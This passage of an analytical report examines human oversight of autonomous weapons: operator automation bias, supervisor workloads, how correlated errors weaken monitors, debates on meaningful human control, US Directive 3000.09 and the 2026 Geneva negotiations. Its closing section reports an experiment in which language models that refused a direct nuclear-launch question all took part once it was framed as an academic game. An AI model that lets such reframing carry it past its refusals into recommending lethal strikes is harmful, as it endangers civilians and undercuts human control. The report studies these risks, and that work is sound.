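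The West Point comparison is only indirect support for AI training. The academy selects its students as well as training them, and nobody assigned people to the training at random. After the researchers controlled for group, participants' measured background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Something about the cadets seems to have helped, but it may not have been their AI lessons.

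Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changed answers that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But people with a moderate background relied on AI advice most, so a short familiarisation course could conceivably make operators trust the machine more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. An army could test this cheaply by planting false targets in exercises before and after the course.

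### Displays of uncertainty

People can sometimes use information about an adviser's reliability. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. This information made little difference to the young civilians.

That description was a single sentence about the adviser as a whole. A display on the supervisor's console would have to show how likely each flag is to be wrong, which is much harder. The recognition score, the obvious number to show, can stay high in dust or against a good decoy, when the supervisor most needs a warning, and showing a high score beside a wrong answer could do more harm than showing no score.

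Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Designers could easily apply this by, for example, showing supervisors the picture first and the software's label only after they have made a judgment. The experiments always used that order, so we cannot tell from them how much it helps. It also takes time, and a crew does not have enough when a missile is 29 seconds away.

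### Fewer systems per person

Giving each supervisor fewer munitions shortens the queue more than proportionally. The table again assumes that each munition sends one request every five minutes on average, that requests arrive at random, and that each decision takes 12 seconds.

| Munitions per supervisor | Average time between requests | Average wait | Distance flown while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
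| 20 | 15 seconds | 24 seconds | 1,200 metres |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 4 seconds | 200 metres |
| 5 | 60 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 75 metres |

Halving the number of munitions cuts the wait by five-sixths and could give the supervisor more time for difficult cases. These figures cover only waiting times and don't measure how well people judge what they see. Using four supervisors for twenty munitions also takes four times as many people as using one, and reducing staff is one of the main reasons to buy such weapons.

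Splitting the work among several supervisors can make a fault that affects all the munitions harder to notice. In the earlier dust example, the munitions flagged about 28 vehicles where the commander expected 10. A single supervisor would probably find that odd. With four supervisors, each would see about seven flags instead of two or three, a difference that is easier to attribute to chance. Somebody would still need to watch the total.

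### Time to seek more information

Extra time helps a supervisor only if new information can arrive during it. With a few more seconds, the Patriot crew would probably have seen the Tornado change its flight path, and with a better radio link they might have been warned that friendly aircraft were returning. A supervisor who has only a single still image gains much less from waiting, unless a second munition can fly past and provide an image from another angle.

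Waiting also has a price when the threat is real. Suppose a pause lets a crew catch a share q of false alerts but lets a share r of real missiles through. If 2 in 11 alerts are false, as in the American engagements of 2003, and the crew counts a friendly aircraft and a missed missile as equal losses, the pause is worthwhile when

(2/11) × q > (9/11) × r, or q > 4.5r.

A pause that catches half of the false alerts is therefore worth having if it lets through fewer than one in nine real missiles. The 2-in-11 figure is crude because it leaves out any false alerts on which crews rightly held fire. It also combines two kinds of threat. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A commander with those figures would have had good reason to require a pause when the anti-radiation missile symbol appeared,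 while letting crews fire quickly at ballistic missiles.

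## How is the work divided between designers, commanders and monitors?

A commander who orders Patriot crews to pause for one symbol and fire quickly at another makes a rule in advance, which the crews then apply under pressure. Writers on military AI disagree about how much to decide in advance. Some would settle nearly everything before launch and have people watch only for breakdowns, while others want a person to judge each attack shortly before it happens.

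### The white van

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues for deciding early. In his example, intelligence has linked a reported threat to a white van, and the soldiers looking for it know little else. Any white van they see may carry explosives or be harmless. To tell the difference, they look at how the van moves, the time of day, whether it is near a known threat and whether its behaviour is odd for the area.

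Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person on the spot can weigh such cues. Santoro argues that if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for deciding who dies.

People and machines both face a trade-off between missed threats and wrongful strikes. Santoro wants military doctrine, the rules of engagement and accountable leaders to set the balance beforehand, because operators under time pressure cannot set it consistently. He is right. The choice between the loose and strict recognition settings for the loitering munitions is a decision of this kind, and supervisors left to make it on the spot would choose differently from one another.

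In his scheme, operators still monitor the system, with help from software, and step in if the pattern of engagements is drifting from what planners expected or the outputs suggest a fault. He rejects relying on a hurried operator, who has no more information than the system, as the main safeguard against wrong decisions.

### Where Santoro's argument is weak

A cue can be regular and still be missing from the training data. A soldier who has patrolled a street for a month may know that the baker's white van comes past at five every morning. Engineers could have included this in the model if anyone had recorded it, but their training images came from another city. Santoro's argument requires the model to contain the cue on the day of the attack, but he shows only that somebody could have put it there.

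A model can also learn a cue that nobody intended. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A model trained to identify dangerous vans could likewise learn to use dust as a cue if engineers collected most of their examples of dangerous vans on desert roads.

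Santoro responds to the objection that combat is too varied for any dataset. He asks why one operator under extreme pressure would do better in a situation that a model with extensive operational data cannot handle. He thinks intuition is most likely to fail in unfamiliar cases, and that rules set in advance matter most there. But his comparison assumes that the model and the operator must both decide immediately from the same information, and a person can often wait or find out more.

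Suppose a district has 200 white vans, one of which carries a bomb. On a given day, the dangerous van has an 80% chance of driving slowly past a checkpoint, and each harmless van has a 5% chance. A van that drives past slowly therefore has only about a 7% chance of being the dangerous one. The soldiers ask a second patrol whether the van is sitting low on its springs, a cue with the same 80% and 5% rates. If the two cues are independent, a van that shows both has about a 56% chance of being the dangerous one. Neither a soldier nor a model could have reached 56% by thinking harder about the first cue.

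Software can wait too, if engineers give it that option. Santoro could fairly say that holding fire and asking for another look is one more rule to set in advance. But the software would have to detect that a case was unfamiliar, which it does unreliably, and somebody would have to supply the extra information. His reply works for an incoming missile, when nobody has time to ask, but is much weaker for a parked van.

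The job Santoro gives to operators is also a problem, because he puts these monitors at "the tip of the spear", where they face the same stress that he says makes overrides unreliable. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists vigilance fatigue and cognitive overload among operators' difficulties, and both could affect a person watching for drift as much as one judging a target. Drift is also hard to see from one console, since detecting even a tripling of wrongful engagements, from 2% to 6%, takes about 99 engagements.

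Santoro's best reply is that his monitors have software to help them and don't have to judge each target in seconds. The reply would be stronger if he moved the monitors away from the fighting. Gaube and colleagues propose a scheme for civil AI in which developers look for patterns in results gathered over days or weeks, and compliance officers can order retraining. A military could have a team at headquarters look for drift in reports from every unit, while operators deal with what is on their screens. Santoro's article has no data comparing how well operators override with how well they monitor, so his preference for monitoring is untested.

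### Control without a supervisor

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026) goes further than Santoro and argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can watch or recall after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that control depends on having people in the policy loop.

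His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can switch off the seismic sensor where soft ground muffles vibration. They can add a camera and require every sensor to agree where military and civilian vehicles mix. They can also load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must never attack.

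If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, it was still under control. He argues that people control what they set in motion but never fully control how it turns out. He compares the person who launched the weapon to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

The grenade comparison leaves out how much longer a weapon can take to strike when it has to search for its target. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that a civilian will arrive at the target. The chance that one arrives is about 0.13% during the four seconds before a grenade explodes, but about 45% during a half-hour search. Wood accepts that longer gaps between launch and impact will probably need more extensive precautions, but he denies that distance or delay can remove control by itself. He may be right about who is responsible for the strike,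 but a person who launches a searching weapon still knows much less about what it will hit than a person who throws a grenade.

Wood also says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is grossly negligent. This definition makes control very easy to have. Elsewhere he uses a stricter one, which requires the user to know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. The stricter definition is more useful because campaigners who demand meaningful control want to prevent wrongful strikes as well as know whom to blame for them. Wood assumes throughout that militaries act in good faith, and he says his argument is not necessarily a case for using such weapons.

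Wood contrasts launching a weapon with relying on decision-support software. A commander who chooses the targets, area and limits and then launches a weapon has made a decision, and the weapon extends the commander's will. An analyst who defers to whatever the software recommends has handed the decision over, despite being "in the loop". Wood calls this "will-offloading" and notes that better design and training can reduce it. A person who approves every strike may therefore have less control than one who approves none after launch.

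### The case for judging each attack

Wood's main opponents include Human Rights Watch. He quotes its 2016 statement that "[h]umans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, similarly thinks that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue from the law of war, responsibility and human dignity that people must keep three roles. A "fail-safe actor" must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, an "accountability attractor" must answer for the result, and a "moral agency enactor", a being capable of moral judgment, must make the decision to kill. They want the amount of human control to vary between weapons.

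The best reason to have a person involved close to the attack is to provide a fail-safe, because events such as a surrender can happen after the commander plans the mission. A commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier could still answer for the attack. A supervisor with 15 seconds to decide and a blurred picture would be blamed for a wrong attack but could do little to prevent it.

Wood objects that a rule requiring direct control of every attack would ban missile-defence systems that militaries have used for decades. He adds that an "attack" in international law can mean a larger combined effort, so a person could control each attack without controlling every strike within it. His objection defeats a rule without exceptions, but it is much weaker against one that exempts defence against incoming missiles and requires a person's approval for strikes on vehicles in a busy area.

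### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between these camps. They agree that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, but they argue that a system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

One condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. If a commander wants to spare children, the system must detect children when they are there, report none when they are not, and act accordingly. A munition that recognises launchers by the sand around them fails this condition even if it happens to destroy a real launcher, because it would also have attacked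 a bus parked on the same sand.

Wood objects that a thermostat does not respond to anyone's moral reasons but is still under its owner's control. If it leaves the office too cold for a sick visitor, the owner simply forgot to change the setting. He also points out that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because people make the decisions.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system and allow designers to meet the condition by changing the surroundings. For example, a driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists could have its own lane. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from building sites works in the same way. But they concluded in 2018 that a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control, and a square full of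 ordinary traffic is such an environment.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible, but need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

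Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the munitions' programmers know that dust ruins the recognition software, but assume that avoiding dust is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but has never heard about the problem. No one has both the knowledge and the responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a responsibility gap. A military could look for such gaps before a mission by asking the commander to explain under what conditions the weapon fails.

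### The commander's layer

Designers build the weapon, and a commander then decides whether to use it, where, for how long and against what kinds of target. Just Security argues that people often overlook the commander's role and that it can do more than last-minute intervention. Operators at the console, whose role is narrower, guide the weapon with updates, observe it and stop engagements that go wrong. In some ways they have the least control of anyone involved.

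Commanders are well placed because they can change what a weapon will encounter. Suppose an area contains ten tanks and five working bulldozers by day, and Wood's anti-tank weapon cannot tell them apart. One in three vehicles that match its target profile is then a bulldozer. If only one bulldozer works at night, the proportion falls to one in eleven with the same software.

They need a lot of information to do this well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon:

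- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission needs closer human supervision
- whether staff could deactivate the weapon immediately
- whether an enemy could tamper with it or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. They are responding to the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who thinks following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough to keep such weapons under control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also treats knowledge as the basis of control, including knowledge of what else is in the target area.

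Just Security is more optimistic about the technical side. Commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets, because specialists can explain the risks. But the specialists have to give commanders the right figures. A commander who hears only the error rate in clear air may send the munitions into a dust storm. Commanders also need to know which conditions nobody has tested.

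Commanders, however, have a reason to prefer looser limits, because a smaller area or shorter time limit makes the mission less likely to succeed. A higher authority should therefore set the loosest limits allowed on area and time, as with the loosest recognition setting.

### A grid for finding gaps

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum published a broader scheme in 2021, the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. It is a grid in which the technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people working with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise both. Each layer has a box for before, during and after the weapon's use. Manheim and Homewood, who distinguish control from oversight, count only four of the nine boxes as control: the technical and socio-technical boxes before and during use.

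The grid is most useful for showing which boxes are empty. For the munitions, the supervisor fills the socio-technical box during use. If jamming cuts the link, or the commander chose a setting without supervision, that box is empty and more of the control has to come from the boxes before launch. The governance box during use is a problem even for ordinary weapons, because armed forces fill it with a targeting process that they run themselves and no independent body monitors.

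Schipper's master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (2025), applied the framework to the Dutch army, using three policy documents and eleven interviews with military staff. It found weak points in all three periods. Thorough legal reviews before use were hard to carry out, autonomous weapons could not reliably meet legal requirements when given authority during targeting, and accountability weakened in reviews afterwards. The framework helped him locate these problems but did not provide solutions. Interviews can show where staff expect trouble, but not whether filling a box in the framework would prevent any wrongful strikes.

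### When another layer helps

An extra layer is valuable only if it catches errors that the other layers miss. Suppose a design passes 2% of wrong targets and a monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 0.2% of wrong targets get through both. But if the monitor cannot detect half of the design's errors, that half, 1% of all wrong targets, gets through. The monitor misses 10% of the other half, which adds 0.1%, for a total of 1.1%.

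In general, if the design passes a share d of wrong targets, a share c of those errors also blinds the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest, the share that gets through is

d × [c + (1 − c) × m].

The table shows what happens when these values change.

| Design passes (d) | Errors that blind the monitor (c) | Monitor misses of the rest (m) | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 10% | 0.2% |
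| 2% | half | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2% | half | 1% | about 1.0% |
| 2% | a tenth | 10% | about 0.4% |
| 10% | half | 10% | 5.5% |

If the design and the monitor share half of the errors, making the monitor ten times better at catching the rest has almost no effect. Reducing the shared portion from half to a tenth cuts the number of uncaught errors by about two-thirds. Money for a better monitor is best spent on making it different from the design, for example by giving the supervisor a second camera angle or a source of information that the software does not use. If the software and the supervisor rely on the same camera, smoke in front of it affects both. A false satellite signal can make the area check give the wrong result and put the munition in the wrong place on the supervisor's map.

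Testers can easily miss this problem. The supervisors in this example may miss only 10% of test errors chosen to be easy for a person to spot, but they will miss 55% of a fair sample of the software's own mistakes. The second figure is what matters, because those are the mistakes supervisors have to catch in operation.

The last row of the table shows how a monitor can make things worse. If designers rely on the monitor to catch errors and let the share they pass rise from 2% to 10%, then 5.5% get through, compared with 2% under the original design with no monitor.

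Mission limits also reduce the number of wrong targets a weapon encounters. With 990 ordinary vehicles in the square and half of the errors shared, about 11 get through. If the commander chooses an area with a tenth of the traffic, about one does, without any improvement in the software or the supervisor. However, the commander's information about the traffic must be correct, and it should not come only from the same cameras and software.

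### Who should decide what

Layers of oversight also depend on people sharing what they know. Army tests had found classification errors in the Patriot system, but nobody told the crews who operated it in 2003. Troops also have to report the weaknesses they see, because designers cannot correct problems they don't know about.

The following division gives each decision to people who have the relevant knowledge, or can get it, while there is still time to act.

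| Decision | Who should make it | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| How many missed targets to accept to avoid one wrong strike | Senior leaders with legal advice, before use | Measured error rates at each possible setting |
| Which sensors, training data and built-in limits to use | Designers | Expected conditions of use, legal limits and reports of past failures |
| Whether, where and when to use the weapon, and against what | The commander | Error rates by condition, a list of untested conditions and recent information about civilians |
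| Whether to stop a particular attack | The supervisor, if there is time to judge it | The commander's limits, a view independent of the software and a working way to abort |
| Whether the system is drifting | A monitoring team away from the fighting | Flags, software versions and strike outcomes from every unit |
| Whether to suspend, retrain or retest the system | Senior leaders, with designers and testers | The monitoring team's findings and the logs behind them |

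## What do current laws and military rules require at each stage?

No rule requires armed forces to divide decisions between design and operation. Existing rules differ in legal force. The law of armed conflict binds every state at war, while US Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, whose leaders can rewrite it. The text diplomats have drafted in Geneva isn't yet binding.

The law of armed conflict contains duties for each stage. States party to Additional Protocol I must review a weapon's legality during design or purchase, verify targets when planning, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. But the law leaves states to decide what equipment they need for this, and no clause requires munitions to have a video link or an abort button. Attackers must cancel an attack, for example, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. If nobody can watch the twenty loitering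 munitions after launch, nobody will see that a target is not military. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians, and a lawyer could argue that sending unwatched munitions into a busy square breaks that duty. This is a good argument, but it depends on the conditions in the square.

### The American directive

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its best-known provision requires designers to build systems that will later allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..."

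The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. It explained in a 2018 paper that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not include steering it or approving each target. A commander who studies the square, sets the limits and launches the munitions may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody supervises the munitions afterwards. The directive does not require a person in the loop or on the loop. This helps explain why the AI company Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons. AP has covered the dispute over that contract.

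Designers and testers have the most specific duties. They must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. For example, a munition that can no longer determine its position would have to hold fire or contact the operator.

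This is about as close as the directive comes to requiring runtime monitoring, because a weapon cannot stop at its limits unless something detects that it is about to exceed them. The directive also requires the Pentagon to build AI systems so that people can switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. It sets no standard for how quickly or reliably either safeguard must work.

The duties for planning and operation are more general. Operators need training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and a console they can readily understand. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must use it with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

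Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are approvers both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Two rounds are sensible because the design is still cheap to change at the first and test results are available at the second.

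Many weapons are exempt from this review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, but a recent defence law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. A waiver does not remove the duties to design and test the weapon properly.

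The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones or any system that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System, even if the software recommends targets.

### A new targeting doctrine and an overdue update

Decision-support software comes under the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how staff choose what to attack. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document, reports that a new chapter on the future predicts a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

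This is a forecast, not an order, and the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Even so, the predicted change would have people monitor actions instead of approving them, and the Patriot's record gives little reason to expect them to do this well. Planners who take the forecast seriously need to work out what the monitors must be able to see and stop.

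In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be current practice, but the directive does not require it. The official's statement also seems inconsistent with the Phalanx, though the official might not count the gun's fixed rules as AI.

In June 2026, President Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies in a memorandum to adopt AI faster. AP reports that the memorandum also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons, to take account of AI's growing capabilities. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon had 90 days to produce one, so the deadline passed in September. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, and the 2023 directive seems to remain in force. The law requires the Pentagon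 to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

When the update appears, the exemptions from senior review will deserve as much attention as the phrase about human judgment, because exempting more weapons could have a larger effect than rewording a standard that is already flexible.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could also change who tests and approves these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to start operating by October 2027. Officials were to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of 2026, and they expect the defence secretary to delegate what powers he can if Congress does not act. The team preparing the command is designing a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's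 *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If Congress also accepts the Senate's proposal to give the command authority over operational tests, one organisation could help to buy the weapons, judge their tests and then use them. That would make the senior review more important as an outside check, and any waiver of it more significant.

### Mission limits in the Geneva text

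The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, would prohibit using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The draft also affirms that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed and lists ways states should ensure it.

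The UN disarmament office's page on the talks (UNODA, 2026) lists further drafts from June, July and September 2026. In August, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested more changes, which delegates debated at the final session. The main changes appear in machine-generated transcripts of that session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

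| Measure | Stage it affects | December 2025 draft | Chair's text debated in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command | Planning and operation | Included | Kept |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Planning | Included | Kept |
| Limit on number of engagements | Planning | Included | Dropped from the list, which still mentions the scale of operations |
| Legal review | Design | States "should" do it | States "must" do it |
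| Simulations in testing | Design | "Realistic" simulations | "Realistic" dropped |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Design | Absent | Restored |
| Taking all the rules into account in design, development and use | All | "Must" | "Should" |

The chain-of-command measure would have a person assess the legal obligations, especially as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. This would stop a state from leaving the legal judgment to software. But a commander could make the assessment before launch, so the measure would not necessarily require anyone to monitor the weapon afterwards.

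Limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements also take effect through settings chosen before launch. Dropping the limit on engagements would be a real loss, because it works even when nobody knows that the recognition software has failed. In the dust example, the strict setting flagged about 8 launchers and 20 other vehicles. If all twenty munitions attack flagged vehicles in the order they turn up, about 14 strikes will be wrong. A limit of ten engagements cuts that to about 7. A limit on the "scale" of operations might have the same effect, but a state could also read it as a limit on area alone.

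The chair's text would also exclude any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Munitions sent to destroy three launchers that a drone photographed that morning would probably fall outside the rules, but munitions sent to destroy any launcher in the square probably would not. Decision-support software falls outside the rules because an officer picks the target, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on the choice.

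One clause would have states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they cannot use lawfully. Türkiye wanted to delete it, arguing that the law of armed conflict regulates the use of weapons, and that bans on making them belong in specific treaties such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Australia could accept the clause if later negotiations settled the details, including exceptions for developing countermeasures.

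In den Bosch, the chair, explained that the wording on testing should keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds, but that delegates disagreed about what counts as a realistic simulation. In the later United Nations transcript, Australia wants the word "realistic" restored because realistic simulations give users confidence in the system, while the United Kingdom wants simulations only where they are necessary. Australia has the better case, because success in a simulator proves little unless the simulator resembles the battlefield. The aim of keeping battlefields from becoming testing grounds is also hard to reconcile with the American plan to let combat performance help decide which autonomous systems to expand.

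### Four disputed words

One of the longest-running arguments was over whether a weapon must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December text contained none of the four words. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers complained in January that language states had previously agreed on was gone. The June draft restored it, and in August the chair removed the qualifier "adequately", which other delegates had found ambiguous.

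In the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate gives the clearest defence of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The text under discussion requires people to judge, from a weapon's expected effects, whether using it would be lawful. They can do so only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability) and it behaves that way consistently (reliability). After an incident, investigators need traceability and explainability to work out what happened and who is accountable.

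The objections differed from one another:

- Russia said that it did not know what the concepts would mean in practice, and offered to help define them.
- The United States argued that no existing rule requires states to understand a weapon in the abstract. It would have kept only reliability, as something for tests to assess in connection with the rules on attack.
- Türkiye pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a learning system is absolutely predictable. It wanted "adequately" or a similar word restored, as did Australia and Singapore.
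- The United Kingdom accepted that outputs should be explainable but suggested dropping "traceable". To engineers, the word refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an output, and not to finding the responsible decision-maker.

Türkiye is right about the qualifier, because no number of trials can show that an error rate is zero. But "adequately reliable" means little until someone sets a figure. Explainability is even harder to define, since a strict reading could exclude most modern image recognition. Russia's request for definitions is therefore reasonable, whatever its motive.

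Dropping traceability would be a mistake. A military can keep records of software versions, training data and sensor readings even for a model whose reasoning nobody can explain. The Pentagon already requires something similar. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a new Pentagon instruction makes software teams record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. The United States therefore seems to object in Geneva more to an international duty to keep records than to keeping them.

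### Control, judgment or care

At the March 2026 session, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations rejected the US wording as too weak to protect civilians. Varella writes for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban. States that oppose references to control argue that they have no basis in the existing law of armed conflict. Pakistan answered that the safeguards should be judged by whether they can address this century's problems, not by whether the words are already in the law.

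The wording matters for runtime monitoring. "Good faith" and "care" describe how a person behaves, so a commander who carefully reads a misleading test report and then launches munitions that nobody can recall has shown both. "Control" also concerns what the equipment allows people to do. The American phrase is closer to Directive 3000.09, which also refers to judgment and leaves states of readiness, communication links and abort buttons to be decided for each weapon.

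The British delegation proposed a middle position, preferring the phrase "control and human judgment". It argued that only people exercise judgment, while states place measures of control on their systems. On this reading, a geofence counts as control even when nobody is watching it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a geofence may well be more dependable than a tired supervisor. But a state could then claim control through design limits alone, even where those limits cannot distinguish a launcher from a bus.

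The group adopted its report by consensus in September, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of a later meeting. Türkiye's statement on the report used the British word order, "control and human judgment", and added that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the same transcript. Russia and the United States had wanted to delete the paragraph that applied the rules to design, development and use. They seem to have succeeded at least in part, since Human Rights Watch found no mention of design and development in the final version. This is a serious omission because so many of the dependable limits on this technology have to be built in beforehand.

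### The November decision and national positions

By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. They included 66 parties to the convention, just over half of the total. But the convention makes decisions by consensus, so a single party can block one.

Before the Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen positively or negatively. Campaigners called the mandate watered down.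 It keeps the drafting going, but because decisions require consensus, the states that want the fewest rules have the most power over the result.

Russia and the United States both oppose new binding instruments and argue that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March. Britain was more accommodating in the talks. It stressed that people, not systems, are legally accountable, supported the inclusion of legal reviews, and urged others to separate what they consider essential from what they merely prefer.

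China took a different approach in a 2022 working paper for the group. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to terminate once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing, because militaries rarely want weapons they can never stop, and a working off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon.

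### What no rule yet specifies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor, override and stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a recruitment program may face more detailed oversight rules than software that recommends targets.

Neither the directive nor the Geneva drafts set a minimum monitoring capability. The December text's clause on deactivation uses the phrase "timely manner" without setting a time limit. An abort order that takes 30 seconds to reach a munition may be timely while the munition circles, but it cannot stop a 20-second dive. A state could also meet the clause with a self-destruct device alone, which would limit how long an unexploded warhead stays dangerous but would not let anyone stop a wrong attack.

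The rules also leave open how many weapons one person may supervise, how long a weapon may keep attacking after it loses its link, which faults a monitor must detect, and whether the monitor may depend on the same sensors as the system it checks. These gaps would be fairly easy to fill for a particular weapon. For the munitions, a military could require that the supervisor see every dive begin, that an abort order arrive within two seconds, and that the munitions hold fire after ten seconds without a link. Testers could check all three requirements on a range.

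The same figures would make no sense for a Phalanx, and that is a fair reason to keep them out of a treaty. States could instead agree that each state must set its own figures for every autonomous weapon before using it, and test the weapon against those figures.

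## What changes when the system is built on a language model?

Suppose the commander gives the whole mission to a software agent built on a language model, in ordinary words: "Find the launchers in the square and destroy them, but stay clear of the village." The agent divides the square among the twenty munitions, requests satellite pictures, reads intelligence reports and revises its plan as the munitions report back. "Stay clear" might mean that no munition may fly over the village, that none may attack within 500 metres of it, or that nobody who lives there should come to harm. Testers can time an abort order, but timing would not show which of these meanings the agent acted on.

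### A refusal is not a hard limit

Developers train language models to refuse some requests. Such a refusal resembles a design-stage constraint, but it depends on how the model interprets the request. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models play a game between two invented countries. Each country chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, but only one can choose level 10, a nuclear launch. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine took part.

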